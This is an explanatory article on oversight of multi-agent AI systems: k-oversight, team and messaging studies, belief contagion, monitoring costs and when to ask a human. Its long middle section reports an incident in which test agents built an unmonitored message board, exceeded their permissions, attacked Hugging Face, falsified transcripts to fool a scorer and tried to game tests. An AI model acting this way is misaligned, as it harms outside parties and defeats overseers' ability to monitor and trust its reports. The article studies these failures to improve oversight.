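| A | C | A or C | Fish die | Nobody |
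| B | B | A or C | Fish die | Nobody |
| B | C | A | Fish survive | – |
| B | C | C | Fish die | F3 |

In the second row, F3 could have saved the fish by choosing C. In the third row, F2's choice made harm inevitable, but F2 is not responsible in this sense because F3 could still have caused harm if F2 had chosen B. Nobody is responsible for four of the six harmful outcomes.

If one company controls both F2 and F3, it can always use the two lakes that F1 left free, so it is responsible for every harmful outcome and the process has one-oversight. No division of control over these three factories achieves two-oversight. Mohsen and Naumov show that it is possible with six factories and three AI agents if it takes four loads to kill a lake's fish. Each agent controls one factory in the first half of the sequence and one in the second. After three loads, either every lake has one load and none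 can reach four, or one lake has two. Killing the fish in that lake then takes two more loads, which must come from different agents, so either agent can prevent it by choosing another lake.

Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of control achieves $k$-oversight, some division among just $k$ agents does too. A polynomial-time algorithm can find such a division or show that none exists.

A strategy in their model specifies a move for each exact position in the sequence, which implies that an agent knows every earlier move when it acts. The result can depend on this assumption. If the company that controls F2 and F3 can't see where F1 dumped its load, every plan it could make will kill fish after at least one of F1's two choices. To guarantee that the fish survive, the company needs a message from F1 or its own view of the lakes.

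The file-transfer example already has two-oversight, since A can withhold a file and B can decline to send it. But without the other's observation, either agent can guarantee safety only by blocking 10% of transfers. The definition is based on how many agents could prevent harm, regardless of how many transfers they would have to block to do so. Mohsen and Naumov describe two-oversight as a defence against a single rogue agent. This defence works only if the other agent uses its power to prevent harm, and it may not if it relies on what the rogue agent tells it.

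### Teams with and without a checker

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team, in 260 combinations of language model, task set and organisation:

- In an independent team, agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a decentralised team, every agent exchanges messages with every other, and they debate until they settle on an answer.
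- In a centralised team, a lead agent assigns the work and checks the results.
- A hybrid team has a lead agent and also lets the others message each other.

| | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Reasoning turns | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Overhead | 0% | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |
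| Error amplification | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues estimate the error amplification factor from the text that the agents generate, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. A factor of 17 for independent teams doesn't mean that they give 17 times as many wrong answers. By the average completion rates in the table, an independent team fails 1.18 times as often as a single agent (63.0% against 53.4%), and a centralised team 1.01 times as often. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3. Once they controlled for the teams' other features, the amplification factor had no significant effect on performance.

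Agents in an independent team don't communicate with each other, so they can't copy one another's errors, but nobody checks their errors before they enter the combined answer. Adding a checker reduced some kinds of error. Single agents left out a fact they had already established in 15.8–25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams and 11.2% for decentralised ones. But calculations drifted from the correct figure more often in hybrid teams (26.4% of cases) than with single agents (20.9–24.1%), which Kim and colleagues attribute to rounding errors passing from agent to agent.

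Kim and colleagues describe the overhead as extra tokens, but their percentages match the increase in turns. They say that all the systems had the same total budget of about 4,800 tokens per trial, which would give a single agent about 670 tokens per turn and a hybrid team about 110. They also report that the three kinds of team that exchange messages completed between a third and a fifth as many tasks per token as a single agent. That is hard to reconcile with equal budgets and similar completion rates, so the number of turns is the safer measure of overhead.

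How much a team gained depended heavily on the task. The next table shows the relative change in performance compared with a single agent.

| Task set | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
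| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

On a sixth set of tasks, done at a computer's command line, independent teams gained 1.7% and centralised teams lost 19.2%. In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while another read the news, so each had something to add. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the ingredients and crafted the item in three steps. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, which took a single search, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. The messages used up the budget without giving any agent new evidence.

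Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could complete about 45% of the tasks alone. The strongest models they tested were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models presumably exceed that rate on more kinds of tasks, which would leave less for a team to add. This finding is about performance, though, and a second agent may still be worth having as a check if an undetected error would be serious.

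### When a message replaces a correct view

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, measured how one message affects another agent's next decision. A sender sees the broad context of a task, and a receiver with a limited local view chooses the next action and its target, for example which file to edit. The receiver decides from its local view alone, with the raw context, or with a message of at most 128 tokens from the sender. The table shows how often the receiver, Qwen3.5-9B, got both the action and the target right. The larger sender has 80 billion parameters, and the equal sender is the same model as the receiver.

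| Task set | Alone | Raw context | Message from larger sender | Message from equal sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextBench (finding relevant code) | 63.3% | 29.4% | 77.5% | 56.5% |
| ToolSandbox (using tools over several steps) | 88.9% | 90.3% | 65.3% | 91.7% |
| BFCL (calling functions) | 98.0% | 100% | 75.0% | 91.0% |
| τ-bench (customer service) | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.9% | 16.7% |

On ContextBench, the larger sender's messages supplied what the receiver lacked, but on ToolSandbox they made its decisions worse. The receiver was right on 64 of the 72 ToolSandbox steps without the message and on 47 with it, so it went from right to wrong on at least 17 steps. The same happened on at least 23 of 100 steps on BFCL. The raw context did no harm on ToolSandbox or BFCL, so the problem was either the short messages or how the receiver used them. These totals don't show whether the messages gave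 wrong advice or only confused the receiver.

Xie and colleagues split the value of a message $M$ into two parts:

$$U(M) = A(M) - \tau(M).$$

Here $U$ is how much the receiver's error falls after it gets the message, $A$ is how much the error would fall for the best possible receiver with the same limits, and $\tau$, the "protocol tax", is how much the message widens the gap between the real receiver and that ideal. $A$ is never negative because the best receiver can always ignore a message, so any increase in error must come from the tax. On ToolSandbox, error rose by 23.6 points, so the tax was at least that large.

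A message that contains everything relevant to a decision, which Xie and colleagues call Bayes-sufficient, can still be unusable to the agent that receives it. They construct a case in which a limited receiver makes no errors with the raw context but does barely better than a coin toss with a shorter, Bayes-sufficient message, because it can't use the message in that form. In an experiment, they replaced plain labels in messages with codes and kept the content the same. Accuracy fell by 13.5 points on τ-bench, 6.0 on ContextBench and 3.5 on ToolSandbox, and didn't change on BFCL.

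An agent may understand a correct message and still take the wrong action. When Xie and colleagues sent identical messages to eight models, GLM-5 identified the right file 74.1% of the time, but identified both the right file and the right action only 38.2% of the time. For MiniMax-M2.5, the figures were 61.3% and 3.6%. In a related test, these models often chose to read a file when the expected action was to edit it. Reading first may be a sensible precaution, so the scores probably overstate the harm.

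A message is more likely to help a receiver that would do badly alone. Across 41 comparisons, replacing a sender as strong as the receiver with a stronger one tended to help when the receiver alone was right less than about 63% of the time, and to hurt when it was right more often. τ-bench was an exception, where the stronger sender did slightly worse even though the receiver was seldom right alone. Xie and colleagues also built a program that decides at each step whether the receiver should get a message. In a small test of 36 ToolSandbox steps, the program withheld the messages and the receiver was right every time, compared with 80.6% of the time when it got a message at every step.

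### How a belief spreads through a group

An error that one agent copies can reach many others. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) examines how an agent's probability of adopting a claim depends on how many peers endorse it. Beliefs spread further in clustered networks, where an agent's contacts also talk to each other, than in random ones. Researchers associate this pattern with complex contagion, in which an agent adopts a claim only after hearing it from several peers, whereas one is enough in simple contagion.

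Requiring several endorsements of a claim may be a weak safeguard in a cluster, because the endorsements may all originate with one agent. If three peers repeat a claim that each got from the same source, an agent that counts them as three pieces of evidence overestimates the support for it. A record of where each peer got the claim would reveal the shared source to both the agent and a monitor.

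In the *Mind Viruses* (2026) experiments, one agent starts with an idea in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task, and tries to spread it by messaging other agents. Two of the ideas were benign and two were misaligned. One of the misaligned ideas was that AI systems should dominate humans. The misaligned ideas generally spread less easily, and mainly among agents running Gemini, whereas the benign ideas spread in both models tested.

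Who could message whom also affected how far the ideas spread. Some versions of the ideas had evolved in a network where every agent could message every other. In a more divided network, these versions often failed to spread past the first agents they reached, though in some trials they went further. Limiting who can message whom may therefore keep a bad idea from spreading, but it also cuts agents off from peers whose evidence could refute it. These were staged experiments, unlike the exchanges on the unauthorised message board at OpenAI.

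Small errors can persist without any agent promoting them. Xie and colleagues model an error of size $\Delta_t$ in a team's shared files or plans, of which a share $\lambda$ carries over at each step. While nobody fully repairs the error, its size after $h$ steps is

$$\Delta_{t+h} = \lambda^h \Delta_t,$$

if $\lambda$ stays constant. If half the error carries over, about 3% is left after five steps. If all of it does, the error stays until someone removes it. The empty contacts file in the AI Village resembles the second case.

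### Sending evidence or sending conclusions

Agents that share only their conclusions can mislead one another even if each reasons perfectly. Suppose agents answer a yes-or-no question in turn, with both answers equally likely at the outset. Each agent has independent evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. It can see all the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them. If its evidence and the earlier answers balance out, it follows its own evidence.

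If the first two agents agree, the third should join them even when its own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Its answer then reveals nothing about its evidence, so the fourth agent is in the same position, as is every agent after it. Economists call this an informational cascade. The first two are both wrong with probability 0.09 and both right with probability 0.49. If they disagree, their answers cancel out and the next two agents start afresh. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability

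$$\frac{0.09}{0.09 + 0.49} \approx 15.5\%,$$

however many agents join. If 21 agents share their evidence instead and go with the majority of it, they are wrong only about 2.6% of the time.

The calculation assumes that agents can use all the evidence they receive. Qwen3.5-9B couldn't do this on ContextBench, where the raw context cut its accuracy by more than half. OpenAI's models mostly did better on the same tasks with the raw context than without it, so whether to send it depends on the model receiving it. A short conclusion with a link to the evidence would be usable by a weaker model, and a peer or monitor could still check the conclusion. For example, agent A could send "no private data" with the passages it relied on, and agent C could open the file if those passages looked incomplete.

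C also needs to be able to act on a disagreement, by blocking the transfer or alerting a human. If it can only send A an objection, A may ignore it. Designers could require C to record its own judgement before it reads A's message, which would keep the 18% of disagreements visible to an overseer but would mean reading every file twice.

A and C can make the same errors even if they read the files separately, particularly if they run on the same model. If C repeats half of A's mistakes because both misread the same kinds of file, both are wrong in 5% of cases instead of 1%, and the human sees no disagreement to warn them. Using different models might reduce this overlap, but it may also bring in a weaker agent. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Decentralised ones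 gained about 2 points, which Kim and colleagues attribute largely to the stronger member.

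## What happened when OpenAI's agents set up a message board of their own?

Between May and July 2026, agents at the AI company OpenAI set up a peer channel that nobody had planned and no monitor was reading. Hundreds of them used it to organise an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two reports on the incident came out on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what the agents did and what reasons they gave. It is by two researchers from the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

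### Why the agents looked for each other

The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a set of 898 security tests. Each test gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tests in July and meant to isolate them from one another. But the agents all got software packages from the same service, where they could leave notes for one another, so the service became a peer channel, like the shared folder in the AI Village.

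Many agents had a strong reason to look for help. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tests (22%), and some of these are probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tests agents discussed on the board. Agents that were allowed to work longer were also more likely to join the board.

Training had prepared the agents to set up their own message board. OpenAI trains its leading models to exchange messages through an official collaboration tool. It later reviewed its training records and found that, in rare cases, agents had also improvised channels when the tool was switched off, and that training had reinforced this. OpenAI believes the habit generalised from the official tool. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious forms, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply.

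Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

### What people at OpenAI could see

The table combines the dates in the two reports.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people saw or did |
|---|---|---|
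| 12–13 May | In a training run, an agent left a note asking for a missing file. Others soon found such notes and added their own. | No alarm reported |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission, partly with information from the board. | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw the disallowed internet access. |
| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the shared service. | A security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to the run and noticed the board. On-call staff advised that the run need not stop. |
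| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents made the service crash. | Responders found the unauthorised administrator access, took the service offline and replaced it with a fresh copy. |
| 7–8 July | Agents set up new boards on the rebuilt service. | OpenAI had resumed its security tests on 7 July. |
| 10–13 July | Agents shared login details that they had found exposed online, then broke into Hugging Face's systems. | No alarm reported |
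| 16–17 July | – | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. |
| 19–20 July | Agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. | A security tool raised an alarm. OpenAI began stopping the tests within six hours and linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day. |

OpenAI staff had noticed the board twice before the attack. Yet OpenAI reports that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the board or the significance of the agents' communication. The overseers had the same problem as a team of agents that don't share observations. One group had seen the messages, another had found the break-in, and the people who decided how to rebuild the service didn't have both facts.

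The repairs of 5 and 6 July removed the login details that all the agents had shared and closed the known routes to administrator rights. The fresh copy also started without the old messages. The repairs weren't meant to stop the agents communicating, and agents were leaving notes again about a day after the tests resumed. Some of these agents ran on the research model, which had been through training while the earlier board existed.

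The decision of 27 June was a different kind of failure. Two weeks before the attack, the responders knew which test the activity came from and that agents were exchanging messages. The attack came from runs that OpenAI started later, so stopping the earlier run would not have been enough to prevent it. But investigating the messages might have kept OpenAI from starting the later runs under the same conditions.

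A monitor that read one trace at a time could have detected the board, because agents that came across it wrote about it openly in their reasoning. One wrote, "We've found other agents!" The unauthorised communication was therefore codiagnosable, meaning that it could be detected without combining the observations of many agents. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but had used them mainly on internal coding work and less on research runs like these.

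OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this estimate after it knew what to look for. An alert would also have had to lead to action, and the one in June did not.

### What the messages achieved

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had already posted 1,188 messages, not counting files.

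Agents used the board to pass on discoveries. On 10 July, an agent found working login details for Hugging Face and posted them. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and another agent repeated the method and published it on the board. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. Agents also passed on unfinished work. When the agent that had started the main board was running low on its compute budget, it sent its notes to a new agent that had the same test and a much larger budget.

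The newcomer became a coordinator. While active, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board, and Wijk and colleagues found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Agents developed rules for who could change a shared file and how to object. These rules sometimes worked. When the agent in charge of one file went silent, a teammate announced that it would take over, waited for objections and only then replaced the file. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a riskier plan before going ahead.

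Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tests, because the results could help other agents cheat. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have done alone, though they find it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. In the period they studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the program that scored the tests.

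The agents worked out within hours how to calculate the hidden text without solving the tests. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the text. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated text, and much of their effort was unnecessary. The first agent on the main board presented the check to its successor as fact, and learning how the scorer worked became the main motive for attacking Hugging Face.

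Agents corrected other errors through the board. Several tried to predict when the next wave of automatic restarts would affect their sandboxes, the closed computing environments they worked in. Others soon reported restarts that didn't fit the predictions. Any agent could check such a prediction against what happened in its own sandbox. The belief about the scorer was much harder to check, because submitting an answer ended an agent's run.

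The presence of others also gave agents a reason to carry on. One wrote that breaking into outside systems was beyond the scope of its task, but continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It is less clear how often this was decisive. Wijk and colleagues had a language model sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several reasons:

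| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the test, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The researchers didn't check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because they hoped to learn something useful for cheating on the tests, and loyalty to other agents came second. The board also mattered to the first group, because they learned from it that the attack was under way and working.

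### How many agents objected

Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts, which include the model's full reasoning, for agents that considered warning a human. They found between three and six, fewer than one in 200, and none of those agents gave the warning. One agent reasoned that reporting exposed login details wasn't its task, and another noted that there was no user to notify. Some agents took their concerns to the message board instead, as if it were in charge.

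The report describes one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's servers, but kept using login details it had no right to use. There is no full count of refusals. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined, so at most about 50 did not. Some of those may have been busy with something else.

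In one case, an agent gained access to an email account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset. It asked the board for consent and dropped the plan after another agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to gain access. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns only rarely limited what agents did.

In the off-switch game, an agent can always ask a human and get an answer. These agents had no obvious way to ask, and they didn't look for one. A simple way to report concerns might have helped the few that thought of warning someone, but it would have been a poor substitute for monitoring because nearly all the agents never considered warning anyone.

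### What the records later revealed

The overseers had failed to watch the board, but it became a detailed record of the incident. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, and Wijk and colleagues matched the messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. They needed the transcripts because the messages were short, full of abbreviations and hard to understand without context.

How much the researchers could trace depended on how many transcripts they had. OpenAI first gave them about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In a sample of 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack, and the researchers could identify the writers of only three. OpenAI later identified the writers of six through a more thorough search. After OpenAI supplied the fuller set of about 1,300 transcripts, the researchers drew a new sample of 100 messages and traced 93 of them to the exact actions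 that produced them. They could then work out how the agents' projects had developed, and they learned that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A single transcript could reveal that something was wrong, but tracing the attack to its sources took nearly all of them.

The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them from places where an agent happened to see a clock, such as when it asked its computer for the date. When they tested the method on known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. They wouldn't have needed to estimate if the platform had recorded the time of every action.

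At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain falsified tool calls, in which the record doesn't match what the agent's computer did. All the cases the researchers found were small tests. In one, a command should have returned the word "REAL", but the agent inserted a different word into the transcript. Judging by their reasoning, the agents wanted to deceive the automated scorer and only rarely thought about hiding anything from humans. They didn't alter their reasoning, so a reader could still learn from it what they were doing. More skilful falsification would be harder to find, and the researchers can't rule out that they missed some.

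The two reports appear to disagree. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders or monitors receive. Wijk and colleagues say the transcripts OpenAI gave them contained outputs that agents had altered. Perhaps the graders and monitors read a different log, but neither report explains the discrepancy. Until someone does, an overseer shouldn't assume a transcript is accurate just because the platform produced it.

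### How far the evidence reaches

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for these tests so that it could measure the models' full abilities. The agents ran without the filters that block dangerous security work in OpenAI's products, without the usual standing instructions and without a second model that reviews risky actions. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. The rate at which these agents joined the attack is therefore weak evidence of how often the same models would misbehave in ordinary use.

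Wijk and colleagues mostly studied the week from 7 to 13 July. By agreement with OpenAI, they did not assess its safeguards, its response or how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the first notes in May and the decision on 27 June. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the researchers say they marked any removal important to their conclusions.

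Because the transcripts were so long, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, read most of them. They noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They found no case in which it lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

Nobody ran the same tests with a board that humans or a monitor could read, or with no board at all. The incident shows how much agents can do with a peer channel when oversight fails, but not whether they would have behaved better on a channel they knew was monitored. They might have used that channel honestly or moved their less acceptable messages elsewhere.

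### Isolation as a remedy

OpenAI has removed the shared package service from the research environment where the incident began. It now runs risky code in sandboxes with a stronger barrier between the agent and the host computer. Two independent layers of network controls limit what each sandbox can reach. OpenAI says communication between agents is useful for dividing up work, but it plans to train agents to be wary of messages that arrive over unverified channels.

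Isolation can stop one agent's discovery from reaching a thousand others, but it is hard to achieve because any place where one agent can write and another can read can serve as a peer channel. In this incident, Wijk and colleagues found that agents also exchanged files through an outside storage service and through datasets on Hugging Face, although these carried only a small part of the traffic. They also report that improvised message boards have appeared in incidents with other companies' agents, and refer to a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on unsanctioned behaviour during its security tests. The habit is therefore unlikely to come only from the way OpenAI trains its models.

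An isolated agent can also misbehave. On 8 May, four days before the first message, an agent that couldn't open the files for a spreadsheet task tried and failed to break through the shared service to the internet. No other agent was involved. Isolation would not have revealed this attempt to an overseer, who would have needed a monitor channel to see it.

OpenAI is therefore extending its monitoring as well. Monitors that read the models' reasoning and actions now cover the training and testing of its leading models, and the company aims to cover every run in which a model has access to tools. It wants to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds, and plans to make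 unauthorised coordination between agents a reason to escalate.

The 30-minute rule addresses the failure of 27 June, because doubt now leads to a pause instead of letting a run continue. If everything works, the pause comes an hour after the monitor's alarm. At Hugging Face, the agents went from controlling one part of one system to broad control over several in just under 13 hours, so a pause after an hour would have been fast enough to prevent most of the damage. It would be too slow to prevent harm from a single action, such as sending a private file to a public address.

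## What does sharing cost, and when is an observation worth sending?

Someone has to pay to record, store and read everything that OpenAI wants its monitors to cover, and agents that share observations with one another face similar costs:

- **Transmission.** Messages use bandwidth between robots and tokens between language models. Kim and colleagues' hybrid teams took about six times as many reasoning turns as a single agent.
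- **Computation.** The receiver has to process every message, including those that change nothing. A monitor that runs on a language model has to read each record it checks.
- **Storage.** A record is useful for tracing only if it still exists when someone starts to investigate.
- **Attention.** Human reviewers can read only a small part of what agents produce.
- **Exposure.** Each extra recipient or copy of private data is another place from which it can escape.

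Waiting for a message also takes time, which can matter more than all of these when harm happens quickly.

### The value of a message

The value of a message is the expected loss without it minus the expected loss with it:

$$V = \mathbb{E}[L \mid \text{no message}] - \mathbb{E}[L \mid \text{message}].$$

Here $L$ is the loss from the receiver's decision. If the message costs $c$, it is worth sending when $V > c$. $V$ is never negative for a receiver that uses information optimally, but Xie and colleagues' experiments show that it can be negative for real agents.

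In the file-transfer example, suppose a needless refusal causes a loss of 1 and a harmful transfer causes a loss of 100. When Agent A sees a private file and knows nothing about its destination, releasing the file has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10. Refusing has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so A refuses. Since 10% of files are private, the average loss is 0.09 per transfer. A report from Agent B about the destination eliminates this loss.

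If B reports every destination, the messages cost $c$ per transfer, so sharing is worthwhile when $c$ is below 0.09. If A asks B only when it sees a private file, and the request and report count as one message, the cost is $0.1c$ per transfer, so sharing is worthwhile when $c$ is below 0.9. The limit is ten times higher because nine out of ten broadcast reports concern files that A would release anyway.

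B could also report only public destinations, and A could treat silence as a sign that the destination is not public. This is event-triggered communication, in which an agent sends a message when its observation meets a set condition. B again sends a message for 10% of transfers, so the limit is still 0.9, as long as A can rely on B's silence.

Making the harm worse doesn't make B's report more valuable to A. If a harmful transfer caused a loss of 10,000 instead of 100, A would still refuse every private file without the report, and the report would still save only the needless refusals. But an overseer has to allow for an agent that doesn't refuse. If A released every private file, 1% of transfers would be harmful, which at a loss of 100 each averages 1 per transfer. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 5% chance that A behaves like this, and that otherwise A and B prevent all harm themselves.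 A monitor that receives both facts in time and blocks harmful transfers is then worth 0.05 per transfer, or 5 if each harmful transfer causes a loss of 10,000. A monitor channel can therefore be worth running even when well-behaved agents would gain nothing from it.

### Rules for deciding when to send

Pynadath and Tambe compare three rules for an agent that discovers its team has reached a goal. Its teammates may not have noticed and may waste effort by continuing to work toward it.

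1. Under a rule that Jennings published in 1995, the agent announces the fact as soon as it is certain, whatever the message costs.
2. Under STEAM, a teamwork program that Tambe published in 1997, the agent sends the message if $\tau \cdot C_{mt} > C_c$. Here $\tau$ is the probability that some teammates haven't noticed, $C_{mt}$ is the cost of the resulting confusion and $C_c$ is the cost of the message.
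3. Under Pynadath and Tambe's own rule, the agent compares the team's expected reward if it sends the message now with the expected reward if it never does, given everything it has observed. It sends the message if doing so is at least as good.

STEAM applies the value test with fixed numbers. For a private file in the file-transfer example, the chance of a needless refusal is 0.9 and its cost is 1, so the rule gives the same limit of 0.9. But the designers set $\tau$ and $C_{mt}$ once for each goal, so the rule can't adjust if the agent has since seen its teammates stop work, or if so little time is left that the cost of carrying on is almost zero. Pynadath and Tambe found that STEAM tends to send unnecessary messages in a significant range of problems.

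Their own rule does at least as well for the team but takes far more computation. The agent has to consider every possible sequence of states and joint observations, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 10 states, 10 joint observations and five steps, there are up to $(10 \times 10)^5$, or ten billion. STEAM's test takes the same short time however long the task is. An agent using their rule can therefore use more resources deciding whether to send a message than it would use sending it. The agent also doesn't check whether sending the message later would be better still.

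All three rules let the agent that made the observation decide whether to send it. This suits a team with a shared goal, but an overseer can't assume that the agent will recognise what matters or want to report it.

### Why sending on request weakens oversight

When B reports only on request, A decides which transfers leave a joint record. Suppose A mistakes 5% of private files for harmless ones. It never asks B about those files, so B doesn't report these harmful transfers, which make up 0.05% of all transfers. If each one causes a loss of 100, the average loss is 0.05 per transfer.

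A monitor that received both agents' raw observations for every transfer could prevent this loss if it classified the files correctly. Suppose the full record of a transfer costs $c$, the same as a request with its report. Sharing everything costs $c$ per transfer, while sharing on request costs $0.095c + 0.05$, so sharing everything is better when $c$ is below about 0.055. If an agent wanted to send private data to a public address, it would never ask, and the loss would be 1 per transfer instead of 0.05.

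The table compares the main ways to decide what reaches the monitor.

| Method | Reports per 100 transfers | Who controls the record | What the monitor may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| B broadcasts every destination | 100 | Agent B | Anything B leaves out or gets wrong |
| B reports when A asks | 10 | Agents A and B | Every transfer A doesn't ask about |
| B reports public destinations | 10 | Agent B | A public destination that B fails to report |
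| The platform samples 5% of transfers | 5 | The platform | 95% of transfers |
| The platform records everything | 100 | The platform | Events outside the platform's view |

Agents can't influence a random sample, as long as they don't know which transfers it will include. A 5% sample misses 95% of harmful transfers, so it is a poor way to prevent a single one, but it works better for finding an agent that repeatedly causes harm. After 45 harmful transfers, there is a 90% chance that the sample contains at least one. The platform has to sample whole transfers, because if it took 5% of A's records and, independently, 5% of B's, it would have both halves of only 0.25% of transfers.

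A platform can record agents from inside or outside their software. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that most logging systems work inside the agent's software, where they have direct access to plans, messages and tool results but miss activity elsewhere. Other systems record at a boundary, such as the gateway through which agents reach outside services. AgentSight, for example, monitors encrypted connections and the operating system without changing the agent's program. Boundary records cover more of what an agent does but usually contain less context. A gateway record might show that an agent sent a file to a public address, but not why the agent considered the file harmless. The review found few systems that combine both approaches.

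They also point out that no later analysis can faithfully recover evidence that the system never recorded, which limits how far a platform can safely cut its logs. They suggest recording in more detail once something looks suspicious, a form of event-triggered sharing controlled by the platform. The events that led up to the suspicion would still be missing, unless the platform always kept the last few minutes in full and discarded them only if nothing suspicious happened.

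### Learning when to ask a human

Agents can learn when a question is worth a human's time. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, study an agent whose trained behaviour stays fixed while an added layer of control learns when to ask. At each step:

1. The fixed agent proposes an action.
2. The control layer chooses either to go ahead or to ask. At the same moment, the human chooses either to trust the agent or to oversee it.
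3. If the control layer asks and the human oversees, the human can replace the action or shut the agent down. In every other case, the proposed action goes ahead.

In the version they test, both sides receive the same reward:

$$R = -\lambda\,[\text{unsafe action}] - c_{\text{ask}}\,[\text{agent asks}] - c_{\text{over}}\,[\text{human oversees}],$$

where each bracket equals 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Overman and Bayati prove that if the two sides can avoid every unsafe action, some pair of policies does so with the least possible oversight. Neither side can then reduce the cost by changing only its own policy, unless it gives up safety.

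The penalties determine how much risk justifies a human review. If a step has a probability $p$ of harm and oversight would prevent it, a review is worthwhile when $p\lambda > c_{\text{ask}} + c_{\text{over}}$. Overman and Bayati first used a grid world with $\lambda = 50$ and both $c_{\text{ask}}$ and $c_{\text{over}}$ set to 0.1. If we ignore the effects on later steps, a review there is worthwhile when the risk exceeds 0.4%.

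The agent in this grid world first learned a route to its goal, and the researchers then placed lava across the route in three places. The simulated human knew where the lava was but not where the agent was going, and could only replace the agent's move with a random safe one. At first, each side intervened about half the time. By the end of training, each intervened 28.2% of the time, and the rate of unsafe moves had fallen from about 15% to zero.

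A second test used 144 office and household tasks with unclear instructions. In one task, an assistant had to give guests access to a smart lock without knowing exactly which guests or for how long. Two separately trained copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model played the agent and the human. The table shows how often the agent asked and the human oversaw on 30 tasks they had not trained on, averaged over ten training runs.

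| | Risky steps | Safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks | 99.4% | 3.9% |
| "Human" oversees | 99.8% | 2.7% |

Even if an agent asks about only 3.9% of safe steps, its questions could take up a lot of a reviewer's attention in ordinary work. With 1,000 safe steps for each risky one, it would ask about 39 unnecessary questions for every useful one. The rate varied between training runs, from 0% to 19.3%. A language model doesn't get tired as a human reviewer does, and Overman and Bayati say tests with real people have yet to be done.

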